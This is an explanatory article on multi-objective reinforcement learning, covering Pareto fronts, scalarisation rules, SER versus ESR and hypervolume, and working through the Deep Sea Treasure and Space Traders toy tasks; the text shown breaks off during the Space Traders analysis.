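# Toy reinforcement learning tasks with several rewards, and what they show about aligning language models

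## Reward vectors, Pareto fronts and weighted sums

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and shifts towards behaviour that earns higher scores. Multi-objective reinforcement learning uses several scores, one for each thing the designers care about. Researchers do much of their testing on very small invented tasks, such as a grid of a few dozen squares or a single choice among three actions, because they can compute the best attainable trade-offs exactly. Developers face similar trade-offs when they train language models to be both helpful and harmless, but those models are far too large for such a calculation.

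### From one reward to several

The agent is the program that learns. At each time step it is in some state, such as its square on a grid, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. A policy is the rule that assigns actions to states. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the sum of its rewards. If a task has no natural end, a discount factor γ, a number below 1, usually shrinks each reward more the later it arrives. This setup is called a Markov decision process, and the goal of ordinary training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

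A multi-objective Markov decision process differs from the single-objective version only in its reward function, which returns two or more numbers at once. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines it by this reward function together with its states, its actions, the probabilities of moving between states, the discount factor and the distribution of starting states. The numbers returned at each step form the reward vector, and the sum of these vectors over an episode is the return vector. Any two policies can be ranked by expected return when there is a single reward, but not always when there are several. For example, one policy for running a dam may supply more water than another but also flood more often, and their expected returns alone don't determine which is better.

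Some researchers doubt that reward vectors are needed. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal can express every goal. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) reply that converting a vector to a scalar takes two steps, either of which can be impossible, infeasible or undesirable. Someone must first choose a formula that turns the vector into a number, then build an ordinary decision process whose expected return equals that number. Hayes and colleagues object that engineers tend to guess a combined reward, train, look at the behaviour and adjust. They argue that this leaves engineers deciding trade-offs that belong to other people, with a poor understanding of the consequences. For example, doubling the reward for electricity does not double the electricity produced.

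### Dominance and the Pareto front

Suppose a task has three possible policies, with return vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). One policy Pareto-dominates another when it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. None of these three dominates another. For example, moving from (0.4, 0.4) to (1, 0) gains 0.6 on the first objective but loses 0.4 on the second. The third policy would dominate a fourth with returns (0.3, 0.4), because it does equally well on the second objective and better on the first.

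A return vector is on the Pareto front if no available policy can improve on it in one objective without doing worse in another. Here the front contains the original three vectors. The fourth can be discarded whatever the user's priorities, as long as more of an objective is never worse.

### Turning a vector into a number

Choosing among the three requires a scalarisation, which is any rule that turns a return vector into one number to maximise. The most common is the weighted sum, or linear scalarisation, which multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results. It suits cases where the objectives have prices. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine whose policies yield different quantities of several minerals, with the day's price per kilo as the weights. Weighting each step's rewards and adding them up gives the same total as weighting the final return, so the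 problem becomes an ordinary one with a single reward, and standard algorithms apply.

A utility function is the more general notion. It states how much a user values each return vector, and it may be linear or not. The owner of the mine might prefer a site with a little of both minerals, to keep two sets of clients content, even where no pair of prices makes that site the most lucrative. Two non-linear rules recur in the literature. A threshold rule requires one objective to reach a set level and then maximises another; its technical name is thresholded lexicographic ordering. Chebyshev scalarisation (older papers write Tchebycheff) starts from an ideal point p, at least as good as anything attainable, and penalises the largest weighted shortfall from it:

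f(V) = −maxᵢ wᵢ|pᵢ − Vᵢ| − ε Σᵢ wᵢ|pᵢ − Vᵢ|

Here V is the return vector, the w's are weights and ε is a tiny positive number. The second term ensures that an improvement on any objective raises the score. Applied to the three outcomes, with equal weights throughout, an ideal point of (1, 1), ε = 0.01, and a threshold of 0.3 on the second objective, the rules give these scores:

| Outcome | Weighted sum | Threshold rule | Chebyshev |
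|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | fails the threshold | −0.505 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 (best) | −0.306 (best) |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.505 |

A weighted sum never picks the middle outcome, whatever the weights, because that outcome always scores 0.4 and the better of the other two always scores at least 0.5. Deep Sea Treasure, the first toy task below, is designed around this limitation. By contrast, under the Chebyshev rule, every policy on a Pareto front is best for some choice of weights.

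Non-linear rules conflict with the Bellman equation, which most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on. The equation splits the value of a state into the immediate reward plus the value of what follows, and a non-linear score does not split that way. Roijers and colleagues give the example of an agent that collects (0, 3) and then (3, 0), with an ideal point of (3, 3), equal weights and no discounting. Its total equals the ideal point, so its Chebyshev score is 0, but scoring each step separately and adding the scores gives −3.03. The best action can even depend on what the agent has already earned. If utility is the smaller of two totals, and the last choice is between (4, 4) and (0, 5), an agent holding (3, 3) should take (4, 4) and an agent holding (5, 0) should take (0, 5), although both are in the same state.

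### Coin tosses and averages

A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same situation, whereas a stochastic policy may choose its action at random. A mixture policy is a simple stochastic policy that starts each episode by randomly picking one of several fixed policies to follow. If it picks with equal probability between two policies with return vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), its average return vector is (0.5, 0.5), which dominates (0.4, 0.4). The Pareto front therefore depends on which policies are allowed.

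A policy can reach such a point by alternating between actions as well as by choosing randomly. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example by D. J. White with a single state and three actions that give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Among policies that always repeat one action, all three are on the Pareto front. A policy that alternates between the first two actions dominates one that always takes the third when the discount factor γ exceeds 0.5.

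An algorithm needs to learn the full Pareto front only when users insist on deterministic policies and their utility may be non-linear. Otherwise, it can learn a convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every weighted sum. In the three-outcome task, the policies for (1, 0) and (0, 1) form such a set. Roijers and colleagues show that mixtures of the policies in a convex coverage set match or dominate every other policy on average. Users sometimes have good reason to insist on deterministic policies, because a patient may object to a treatment chosen at random, and a town would not want even a small chance of its dam opening every gate.

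An average return of (0.5, 0.5) is also something that no single episode of the coin-toss policy delivers. Whether that matters depends on where the utility function u enters the calculation. There are two standard criteria, with E for the average over episodes and rₜ for the reward vector at step t:

Scalarised expected return (SER): u(E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ])

Expected scalarised return (ESR): E[u(Σₜ γᵗrₜ)]

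Scalarised expected returns (SER) averages the return vectors and then applies the utility function, while expected scalarised returns (ESR) applies the utility function to each episode's return vector and then averages. The two agree when the utility function is a weighted sum. With a utility of √x + √y, a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) scores 1.41 under SER and 1 under ESR, while the steady (0.4, 0.4) scores 1.26 under both, so the two criteria choose different policies. The Space Traders task depends on this difference. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) proves that the best choice under ESR need not be Pareto optimal on average, using three actions with ESR values of 2√0.4, 1 and 1, the same as those of the three outcomes here.

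Papers use these terms differently. That paper uses a "stagewise" ESR, which applies the utility function to each step's reward before adding the results, while *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) treats applying a function to the rewards themselves as a third criterion, alongside SER and ESR.

### One policy, or a set to choose from

If the utility function is settled before training starts, the algorithm needs to return only one policy. Otherwise it can learn a set of policies and leave the choice until later. Roijers and colleagues illustrate the second approach with a public transport system that must limit both travel delays and pollution. If the operator pays for pollution with credits whose price changes daily, replanning every morning may be infeasible, but a set prepared in advance will contain a best policy for each price. In other cases no price exists, such as when a new railway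 line may spoil a view and the committee making the decision may disagree about how much that matters. Its members will find it easier to choose among achievable outcomes than to set weights, which requires them to judge hypothetical trades.

Learning a set of policies takes more computation than learning one. The crude method trains a separate policy for each weighting. In *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2026) call doing this for every trade-off practically infeasible unless the runs share experience. The extra computation brings little benefit when a user's preferences are stable and well understood.

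### Scoring a set of policies

Comparing two algorithms that each return a set requires a score for sets. The most common is hypervolume, the size of the region that the set dominates, measured from a chosen reference point. For example, with the reference point (0, 0), the return vector (3, 1) dominates a rectangle of area 3, and (2, 2) dominates a square of area 4. The two regions overlap in an area of 2, so the set's hypervolume is 3 + 4 − 2 = 5. Adding (1, 1) to the set doesn't change its hypervolume, because that point lies inside the region already counted. Hypervolume is popular largely because a set that completely dominates another has a larger hypervolume.

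When neither of two sets dominates the other, the reference point can decide which has the larger hypervolume. Measured from (0, 0), the point (2, 2) scores 4 and (3, 1) scores 3, but measured from (0, −2) they score 8 and 9. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) warns that a solution outside the region bounded by the reference point contributes nothing. It places the reference point below the worst observed value on each objective, by a tenth of the observed range. According to *Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2020), a distant reference point favours extreme solutions, while a near one gives more weight to moderate ones. In *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a method's score on a simulated spacecraft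 landing with five objectives rose from about 256 million to 3.7 billion when four of the reference point's five coordinates moved from −100 to −150, though the method ranked first both times.

Hypervolume also depends on the units of each objective. If the first objective changes from metres to centimetres, the hypervolume of 5 becomes 500. Every set's hypervolume grows by the same factor, provided the reference point is converted along with the returns, so the ranking within a task stays the same. Hypervolumes from different tasks cannot be compared, however, a limit that *LEMUR* (2026) states for its own results. A gain in hypervolume does not show how much a user benefits. In a reservoir example from Hayes and colleagues, one training iteration nearly doubled expected utility but raised hypervolume by only 30%.

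Expected utility, the measure they favour, finds the best policy in the set for each possible user's weighting and averages the resulting scores. With weights w and 1 − w, a policy with reward vector (3, 1) scores 1 + 2w, and one with (2, 2) always scores 2. If all values of w between 0 and 1 are equally likely, either policy alone averages 2, but the pair averages 2.25 because each user gets the policy that scores higher under their weights. The measure needs no reference point, but it depends on the assumed spread of weights and on the units of each reward, since changing a reward from metres to centimetres changes what a weight of one half means.

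The calculation also assumes that each user receives the best policy in the set. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, argue that an agent that takes the weights as input may score well even if it responds to them badly. A variant in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring the return the agent actually achieves when given each weighting.

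### Why researchers use toy tasks

Both scores are more informative when the maximum is known. In a task with few states, researchers can list the possible policies, compute the true front, and see which points an algorithm missed. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of resource allocation problems, they can find the ideal hypervolume by counting every possible allocation for the simpler problems but not the larger ones. Of the 20 benchmarks that Hayes and colleagues tabulate, 13 have a known front, including four versions of Deep Sea Treasure. The other seven are all simulated moving bodies with continuous controls. The Farama Foundation maintains MO-Gymnasium, a software library with more than 20 such environments. Each returns a reward vector at every step, and a single command retrieves the true front where it is known.

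Small tasks are also quick to run. *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Felten, Alegre and colleagues, attributes much of the weak evidence in reinforcement learning to long training times, because researchers who can complete only a few runs cannot tell whether an algorithm is better or just got lucky.

A small task can also isolate a single difficulty. White's example has one state, so only the ban on alternating can account for the result. The opening example of *AETDICE* (2026) has two steps, and weighted sums, SER and ESR each lead to a different policy in it, so the difference must come from the criterion. But Hayes and colleagues note that existing benchmarks lack the complexity of many real problems, and they ask for more tasks with many objectives, hidden information, several agents and long horizons.

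## Deep Sea Treasure: what weighted sums miss

In Deep Sea Treasure, an agent steers a submarine to one of ten treasures on the sea floor, and the more valuable treasures take longer to reach. Peter Vamplew and colleagues proposed the task in 2011, when the field lacked standard tests, and many researchers adopted it. Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2022) tabulated 14 papers in *A Survey on Discrete Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*. Eight used Deep Sea Treasure, and no other task appeared in more than three.

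### The grid and its ten treasures

The sea is a grid 10 squares wide and 11 deep. The submarine starts in the top left corner and moves one square up, down, left or right at each step. Every column has a treasure at the bottom, and the sea floor drops in uneven stages from left to right. Each step gives a reward vector of two numbers, −1 for time and 0 for treasure, but when the submarine reaches a treasure, the second number is that treasure's value. The episode ends when the submarine reaches a treasure or after 1,000 steps.

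Nothing in the task is random, and a move into the sea floor leaves the submarine where it was. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) proves that for any policy that makes the submarine hit an obstacle or run out of time, there is a better one. Only the shortest route to each treasure matters, and its length is the number of squares to the right plus the number down. The most valuable treasure is nine squares to the right and ten down, so reaching it takes 19 steps.

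The table lists the ten outcomes. Its last column gives the height of a straight line from the nearest treasure to the farthest, measured at each outcome's number of steps.

| Steps | Treasure | Height of the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 3 | 28.3 |
| 7 | 5 | 42.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 48.8 |
| 9 | 16 | 55.7 |
| 13 | 24 | 83.0 |
| 14 | 50 | 89.8 |
| 17 | 74 | 110.3 |
| 19 | 124 | 124 |

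Each larger treasure takes more steps, so none of the ten outcomes dominates another. If the agent must follow a deterministic policy, all ten are on the Pareto front.

### Why a weighted sum finds only two

Let w be the weight on treasure and 1 − w the weight on time. Without discounting, the weighted sum for each outcome is

w × treasure − (1 − w) × steps

The nearest treasure scores 2w − 1 and the farthest scores 143w − 19. The two scores are equal at a weight of w = 18/141, or about 0.13. The nearest treasure scores higher below that weight, and the farthest scores higher above it.

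The other eight treasures never have the highest score, whatever the weight. At a weight of 0.1 on treasure, the nearest treasure scores −0.8, the farthest −4.7 and the 14-step treasure −7.6. At 0.2, the same three score −0.6, 9.6 and −1.2. At the weight where the best choice switches from the nearest treasure to the farthest, both score −0.74 and the 14-step treasure scores −5.83.

The last column of the table shows why. A weighted sum changes at a constant rate along a straight line, so no point on the line can score higher than the better of its two ends. Each of the eight middle treasures lies below the line, so it is worth less than the point on the line with the same number of steps, and it scores lower than that point whenever treasure has any weight. When treasure has no weight, the nearest treasure scores highest because it takes the fewest steps.

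A designer who tries eleven weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, will get the nearest treasure twice and the farthest nine times. Trying more weights won't produce any of the other treasures.

Whether weighted sums can find a treasure depends on the shape of the whole front, not just on the neighbouring treasures. The 14-step treasure is worth 50, well above the line between its neighbours at 13 and 17 steps, which has a height of 36.5 at 14 steps. Weighted sums still miss it because it is far below the line between the two ends of the front. They therefore miss more than the 3 of 10 points that Cassimon and colleagues describe as local concavities, or dips in the front.

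The units of the two rewards determine where the switch occurs. Treasure ranges over 123 units and time over only 18 steps, so a weight of 0.2 on treasure and 0.8 on time still selects the slowest route. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) warn in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that a reward on a much larger scale can dominate the sum even when its weight is small. Dividing each reward by its range moves the switch to a weight of exactly one half and makes the weights easier to interpret, but still no weight selects any of the eight intermediate treasures.

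Researchers knew of this problem before Deep Sea Treasure existed. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) argued in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* that algorithms should return a set of solutions approximating the front, because scalarisation is fundamentally limited in finding Pareto-optimal policies. Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, cite that paper for the limitation relevant here, that weighted sums find only policies in the convex regions of a front. In this literature, a front is convex where it bulges outwards, towards better outcomes, and concave where it sags inwards.

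### Reaching the treasures in between

A threshold rule can select any of the ten treasures. If the user allows at most 14 steps and wants as much treasure as possible, the best outcome is the treasure worth 50. Each of the other treasures is best when the limit equals the number of steps needed to reach it.

The threshold can apply to treasure instead, so that the submarine must collect at least 50 in as few steps as possible. This version is easier to learn because the submarine collects nothing until its last move, so the best move from a square doesn't depend on earlier moves. Under a step limit, the best move depends on both the square and the number of steps already used.

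The Chebyshev rule reaches the middle treasures by penalising the larger of two weighted shortfalls from an ideal point. Here the ideal point is one step and 124 treasure, which no policy attains. The 14-step treasure falls short of it by 13 steps and 74 treasure. With weights of 0.85 on time and 0.15 on treasure, those shortfalls become 11.05 and 11.1, so the penalty is 11.1 (leaving out the tiny second term of the formula). The rule chooses the 14-step treasure because the penalties for the others are higher, at 15.0 for the 13-step treasure, 13.6 for the 17-step treasure, 18.45 for the nearest and 15.3 for the farthest.

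This rule selects every treasure for some range of weights, but the ranges are uneven. It selects the 14-step treasure between about 0.115 and 0.178, and the farthest treasure at every weight above 0.265. With the same eleven evenly spaced weights, it selects only four treasures, compared with two for a weighted sum. Van Moffaert and Nowé note more generally that it is not obvious how to choose weights that cover a front well.

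Learning with the Chebyshev rule is also harder than scoring finished episodes with it. The standard approach extends Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected return from each action in each state. The multi-objective version stores one estimate per objective and applies the scalarisation whenever it compares actions. These estimates cover only future rewards, but under the Chebyshev rule the best action can also depend on the rewards the agent has already received.

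Suppose an agent knows the distance to every treasure and uses the weight of 0.15 from above, but reapplies the rule at each square without counting the steps it has already taken. It first heads for the 14-step treasure. After three steps, the treasure worth 74 is 14 steps away and its penalty has fallen to 11.05, slightly below the original target's 11.1, so the agent changes course. After ten steps, the farthest treasure is nine steps away and has the lowest penalty, so the agent goes there instead. It arrives after 19 steps in total, an outcome the rule ranked fourth at the start.

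Van Moffaert and Nowé note that, for this reason, Chebyshev learning has no proof of convergence to the best policy, though it can still find good solutions in practice. Shah and Jeewa (2025) are less optimistic about scalarisation functions in general. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, which compares algorithms in discrete environments, they say these functions often approximate the front poorly.

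Another option is to scalarise only after learning. Van Moffaert and Nowé's algorithm, Pareto Q-learning, stores a set of return vectors for each action and deletes those that others dominate. It keeps the average immediate reward separate from the set of future returns so that each can converge as the agent learns. Once the sets are complete, the user picks a return vector from those available at the start, such as (−14, 50). The agent takes an action whose set contains that vector and subtracts the reward it receives, (−1, 0). It then looks for an action whose set contains the remainder, (−13, 50), and repeats this until it reaches the treasure.

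The subtraction is needed because an agent that picks any non-dominated action in each state may switch between good plans and end up with a dominated result. Van Moffaert and Nowé say their algorithm can learn the entire front of deterministic policies, whatever its shape, if it explores enough, but they give only an informal argument for convergence, not a proof.

### Beating the middle treasures with a coin toss

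So far the agent has followed deterministic policies. Now suppose it uses a mixture policy, heading for the farthest treasure with probability 13/18 and the nearest with probability 5/18. Its average time is (13 × 19 + 5 × 1)/18 = 14 steps, and its average treasure is (13 × 124 + 5 × 1)/18, or about 89.8. The deterministic policy that takes 14 steps collects only 50. With different probabilities, the mixture averages 50 treasure in about 8.2 steps.

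The same holds for all eight middle treasures. The last column of the table gives the average treasure of a mixture with the same average number of steps, which is always higher than the treasure itself. Under scalarised expected return (SER), where only averages count, the weighted sum therefore loses very little. The two policies it finds form a convex coverage set, and mixing them gives every point on the new front.

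The failure is serious only when users need a deterministic policy or care about individual episodes. The mixture averages about 90 treasure, but each episode collects either 1 or 124. The Space Traders task concerns whether a user who sees a single result would accept that. Van Moffaert and Nowé trace mixture policies to a 2009 paper by Vamplew and colleagues.

The agent can also do this with a single policy. From the starting square, moving down reaches the nearest treasure at once, and moving right leads towards the others. The agent gets the same averages if it moves right with probability 13/18 and down with probability 5/18, then after any move right follows the route to the farthest treasure without further random choices.

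### The convexity theorem

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this works far beyond Deep Sea Treasure. They consider stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, and show that the set of expected returns these policies can attain is convex. This means that if two return vectors are attainable, so is every point on the straight line between them. The front of expected returns therefore has no inward-curving section that a weighted sum would miss.

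The proof requires that the task have finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, an infinite horizon and a discount factor below 1, and that policies be free to randomise. The result concerns expected returns, so it gives no guarantee about a single episode.

The result is easiest to see by counting visits. Let μ(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected return vector is

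V = Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the expected reward vector for that action and the sum runs over all states and actions. If two policies have counts μ₁ and μ₂, averaging the counts averages the returns. A single stationary policy can produce the averaged counts by choosing each action in proportion to its share of the total for that state. Averaging the action probabilities themselves does not generally work, because the two policies may visit a state at different rates. Lu and colleagues give a different proof, which builds a path of small policy changes between the two returns, but they acknowledge that older results on visit counts imply the theorem.

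Lu and colleagues prove that when the agent may randomise, every Pareto-optimal policy is best for some set of non-negative weights. They present this as a correction. By their account, researchers had believed for more than a decade that the returns of stationary policies form irregular shapes, and that weighted sums therefore cannot find every Pareto-optimal policy. The older claim is still right for deterministic policies, as the ten treasures show.

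Li and colleagues later proved that the attainable set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners, and that deterministic policies attain all of its corners. Their proof covers the same kind of finite, discounted task, but also assumes that an episode might start in any state. Deterministic policies can also produce points that aren't corners. In Deep Sea Treasure, they can reach all of the middle treasures, but none of these is a corner of the front once mixtures are available.

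Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove a similar result for tasks that run forever and count undiscounted average cost per step. They assume that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the system eventually settles into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting under every stationary policy.

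Deep Sea Treasure doesn't meet these conditions as they stand, because its episodes end and its rewards are not discounted. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) explains how results for discounted tasks carry over to tasks with a time limit. The states must include the time step, so that the agent never visits the same state twice, and the rewards must be rescaled to cancel the discount. A policy in Deep Sea Treasure may then depend on the number of steps taken as well as the agent's square.

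### Why a weight cannot select a point on a flat face

Weighted sums can miss trade-offs even when the front is convex. With mixtures allowed, the front of Deep Sea Treasure is a straight line from the nearest treasure to the farthest. A user can get an average of 14 steps by mixing the two ends, but no weight singles out that mixture. Any weight other than 18/141 selects one of the ends. At exactly 18/141, every mixture of the two ends has a weighted sum of −0.74, so an average of 14 steps scores the same as an average of 3.

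Lu and colleagues show that the same problem affects convex fronts in general. For almost all weights, the best policy is a deterministic one at a corner of the front. The policies on a flat face are optimal only if the weights are exactly perpendicular to that face, and a tiny error in the weights makes a corner optimal instead. Even with the exact weights, the algorithm may return any policy on the face. Standard algorithms also favour deterministic policies, which rules out most of the front.

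They curve the flat faces by adding an entropy bonus to every objective. Entropy measures how random the agent's choice of action is. It is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. A number α sets the size of the bonus. With the bonus, each weighting has a single best return vector, and a small change in the weights moves that vector only slightly.

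In Deep Sea Treasure, suppose the bonus applies only at the starting square, where the agent moves right with probability p and then heads for the farthest treasure. The best value of p is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(141w − 18)/α))

With α = 1, the agent moves right 10% of the time at a treasure weight of 0.112 and 90% of the time at 0.143. A weight of about 0.134 produces the average of 14 steps. With α = 10, the change is more gradual, so the weight is easier to set. But the agent heads for the farthest treasure in 14% of episodes even when the treasure weight is zero. Lu and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which a larger bonus makes training more stable but moves the agent further from the original problem.

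They tested an algorithm based on this idea on four simulated walking and running robots, with five training runs on each. Its returns, averaged over randomly chosen weights, were higher than those of the existing weighted-sum algorithms they compared it with. On one robot, the largest bonus they tried lowered the final score. These averages are evidence that the bonus helps training, but they don't measure how accurately a user can select a point on a flat face.

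If the rules of the task are fully known, an algorithm can compute the front without searching over weights. Li and colleagues start from one Pareto-optimal deterministic policy and evaluate every policy that differs from it in a single state. They discard the dominated policies, work out which flat faces meet at the current corner, and keep the faces that belong to the front. They then repeat this from each new corner. The method relies on their finding that neighbouring corners almost always differ in only one state, as the policies for the nearest and farthest treasures do here. With two objectives, joining adjacent corners by straight lines gives the whole front, but with three or more, the corners alone are not enough to identify its faces.

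Once the front is known, a non-linear rule can pick a point inside a face. Luo and Pappas prove that if a rule always prefers an improvement in any objective, its best point is on the front and can be reached by combining at most as many deterministic policies as there are objectives. Deep Sea Treasure has two objectives, so it needs at most two policies.

In tasks that run forever, the probabilities must account for how often each policy visits the state where the two policies differ. If the first policy spends 10% of its time there and the second spends 30%, an even blend of their average rewards requires taking the first policy's action with probability 0.25 rather than 0.5.

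### One name, several tasks

Later researchers changed the treasure values, and the changes affect which methods can succeed. Cassimon and colleagues report that Mossalam and colleagues chose new values in 2016 to make the front convex. Van Moffaert and colleagues had published another set, called Bountiful Sea Treasure, in 2014. One public implementation lets users choose convex, concave, linear or mixed fronts.

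If the 14-step treasure were worth 100 instead of 50, it would lie above the line between the two extreme treasures, and a weighted sum would select it at any treasure weight between about 0.116 and 0.172. In a convex version of the task, where each of the ten treasures is best at some weight, an algorithm that uses only weighted sums can recover the whole front. With the original values, the same algorithm finds only two of the ten treasures, so a perfect score on a convex version is no evidence that an algorithm can handle the original.

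Discounting also changes the task. With a discount factor of 0.8, the 14-step treasure is worth 50 × 0.8¹³, or 2.75, from the starting square, while the farthest is worth only 2.23. The farthest treasure is no longer on the Pareto front, because it takes longer to reach than the 14-step treasure and is worth less. Weighted sums can then select three treasures, at 1, 9 and 14 steps.

Cassimon and colleagues ask researchers to report results on the default version alongside any custom one, and to publish the complete settings in a machine-readable file. They say comparisons across non-standard versions can otherwise be impossible.

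### Too easy for modern algorithms

Cassimon and colleagues also argue that the original task has become too simple. They count 60 squares that the submarine can reach, with four moves in each, so Q-learning needs a table of only about 240 entries. Their later survey gives 61 squares and 244 entries. Counting the squares column by column also gives 61, but ten of them hold treasures that end the episode, so the agent chooses a move in only 51. Every move is deterministic, and there are only two objectives. Solving the task with a neural network shows little, because a short table could solve it too.

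Some researchers made Deep Sea Treasure harder by giving the agent a picture of the grid instead of the submarine's coordinates. By the 2022 survey's rough measure, which depends on the size of the image, this raises the number of states from 61 to about 84,500, though the submarine can still be in only 61 places. According to the survey, although pictures make it harder to extract the relevant information, they don't make the underlying task more complicated, and progress in computer vision should remove the extra difficulty.

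Their 2021 paper proposes a replacement with three objectives: time, treasure and fuel. The agent chooses how much to accelerate horizontally and vertically, from −3 to 3 in each direction, instead of moving one square at a time. This gives 49 possible actions. Fuel use is the sum of the squares of the two accelerations, so reaching a treasure quickly uses more fuel than drifting towards it. The agent observes its own speed and its position relative to each treasure. The paper gives upper limits of 7,260 states and 355,740 combinations of state and action.

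Under the new physics, a collision stops the submarine without using any fuel, so the submarine may save fuel by hitting an obstacle instead of braking. Cassimon and colleagues had proved that good policies avoid collisions in the original task, but they could not prove this for the new version.

An exhaustive search found the new front in 33 hours on 28 processors. The front has 26 points, one of which comes from a submarine that does nothing for 1,000 steps and so uses no fuel. The paper excludes that point. The remaining 25 include several combinations of speed and fuel use for many of the treasures, but the treasures worth 5 and 24 no longer appear.

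Nine of the 25 points lie inside the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all, so no weighted sum can select them. Weighted sums may miss more than nine, because they also can't select points on the underside of the hull, where several of the middle treasures lie in the original task. Cassimon and colleagues ran no learning algorithms on their version, which they still class as a toy problem.

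## Space Traders: average results against single results

In Deep Sea Treasure, a deterministic policy gives the same result in every episode, so its average result equals each single result. In Space Traders, a flight can fail by chance. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, designed the task to show a fault in a widely used family of learning methods. Although the task has only two decisions, these methods can settle on a policy that another policy dominates.

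### Two flights and three routes

A trader flies from its home planet to a second planet to deliver a shipment, then flies home with the payment. The trader chooses one of three routes for each flight. The indirect route is slow but always safe. The direct route is quicker, but space pirates sometimes stop the ship. The teleporter takes no time and fails more often than the direct route. If either flight fails, the episode ends.

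The first number in the reward vector is 1 when the trader gets home and 0 at every other step. The second is minus the time taken.

| Flight | Route | Chance of success | Time if it succeeds | Time if it fails | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out | Indirect | 100% | 12 | – | 12 |
| Out | Direct | 90% | 6 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Out | Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Back | Indirect | 100% | 10 | – | 10 |
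| Back | Direct | 90% | 8 | 7 | 7.9 |
| Back | Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three routes out and three routes back make nine deterministic policies. Five of them are on the Pareto front.

| Out | Back | Average return | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | (1, −22) | yes |
| Direct | Indirect | (0.9, −14.5) | yes |
| Indirect | Direct | (0.9, −19.9) | no |
| Teleport | Indirect | (0.85, −8.5) | yes |
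| Indirect | Teleport | (0.85, −12) | no |
| Direct | Direct | (0.81, −12.61) | no |
| Direct | Teleport | (0.765, −5.5) | yes |
| Teleport | Direct | (0.765, −6.715) | no |
| Teleport | Teleport | (0.7225, 0) | yes |

The user wants the shortest average time, provided that more than 88% of missions succeed. Three policies meet that condition, and the fastest takes the direct route out and the indirect route back. It succeeds in 90% of missions and takes 14.5 units of time on average. Reversing the two routes gives the same success rate but takes 5.4 units longer on average, partly because of when the failures happen. A mission that fails on the direct route out takes 1 unit of time, while one that fails on the direct route home takes 19, with 12 on the way out and 7 on the way back.

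No weighted sum of the success and time rewards selects the best policy. When average time reward is plotted against success rate, this policy lies below the straight line between two other policies, at (0.85, −8.5) and (1, −22). At the best policy's success rate of 0.9, the line gives a time reward of −13, and the policy's own time reward is lower. The user therefore needs a threshold rule to select it.

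### How Q-learning reaches a dominated policy

A Q-learning agent applies the threshold rule to its estimates before each flight. Its estimates for the flight out depend on which route home it will choose, so it is easiest to start with the flight home.

At the second planet, the average returns are (1, −10) for the indirect route home, (0.9, −7.9) for the direct route and (0.85, 0) for the teleporter. The teleporter falls below the required 88% success rate. The other two routes meet it, and the agent takes the direct route because it is faster.

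The agent's estimates at the home planet are now based on a direct flight back. They are (0.9, −19.9) for the indirect route out, (0.81, −12.61) for the direct route and (0.765, −6.715) for the teleporter. Only the indirect route passes the test, so the agent takes the indirect route out and the direct route back, the reverse of the best policy.

A common fix for non-linear rules is to add the rewards already received to the estimates before applying the rule. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2021), in *The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning*, tested this on Deep Sea Treasure with a limit of 16 steps. An agent that counted the steps it had already taken learned to collect the treasure worth 50, while one that didn't ended up at the small treasures near the start. The fix doesn't help in Space Traders, because a trader who reaches the second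 planet has received 0 for success by every route. The time already spent depends on the route, but the 88% test doesn't use time.

### Why the right choice depends on other branches

To choose a route home, the trader at the second planet needs to know how often the flight out fails, which it can't learn from a single successful flight. If it always flies out directly, 10% of missions fail on the way out, so the flight home must succeed at least 97.8% of the time (0.88/0.9) to keep the overall success rate at 88%. Only the indirect route is that safe. If it always flies out indirectly, no missions fail on the way out, and the direct route home is safe enough.

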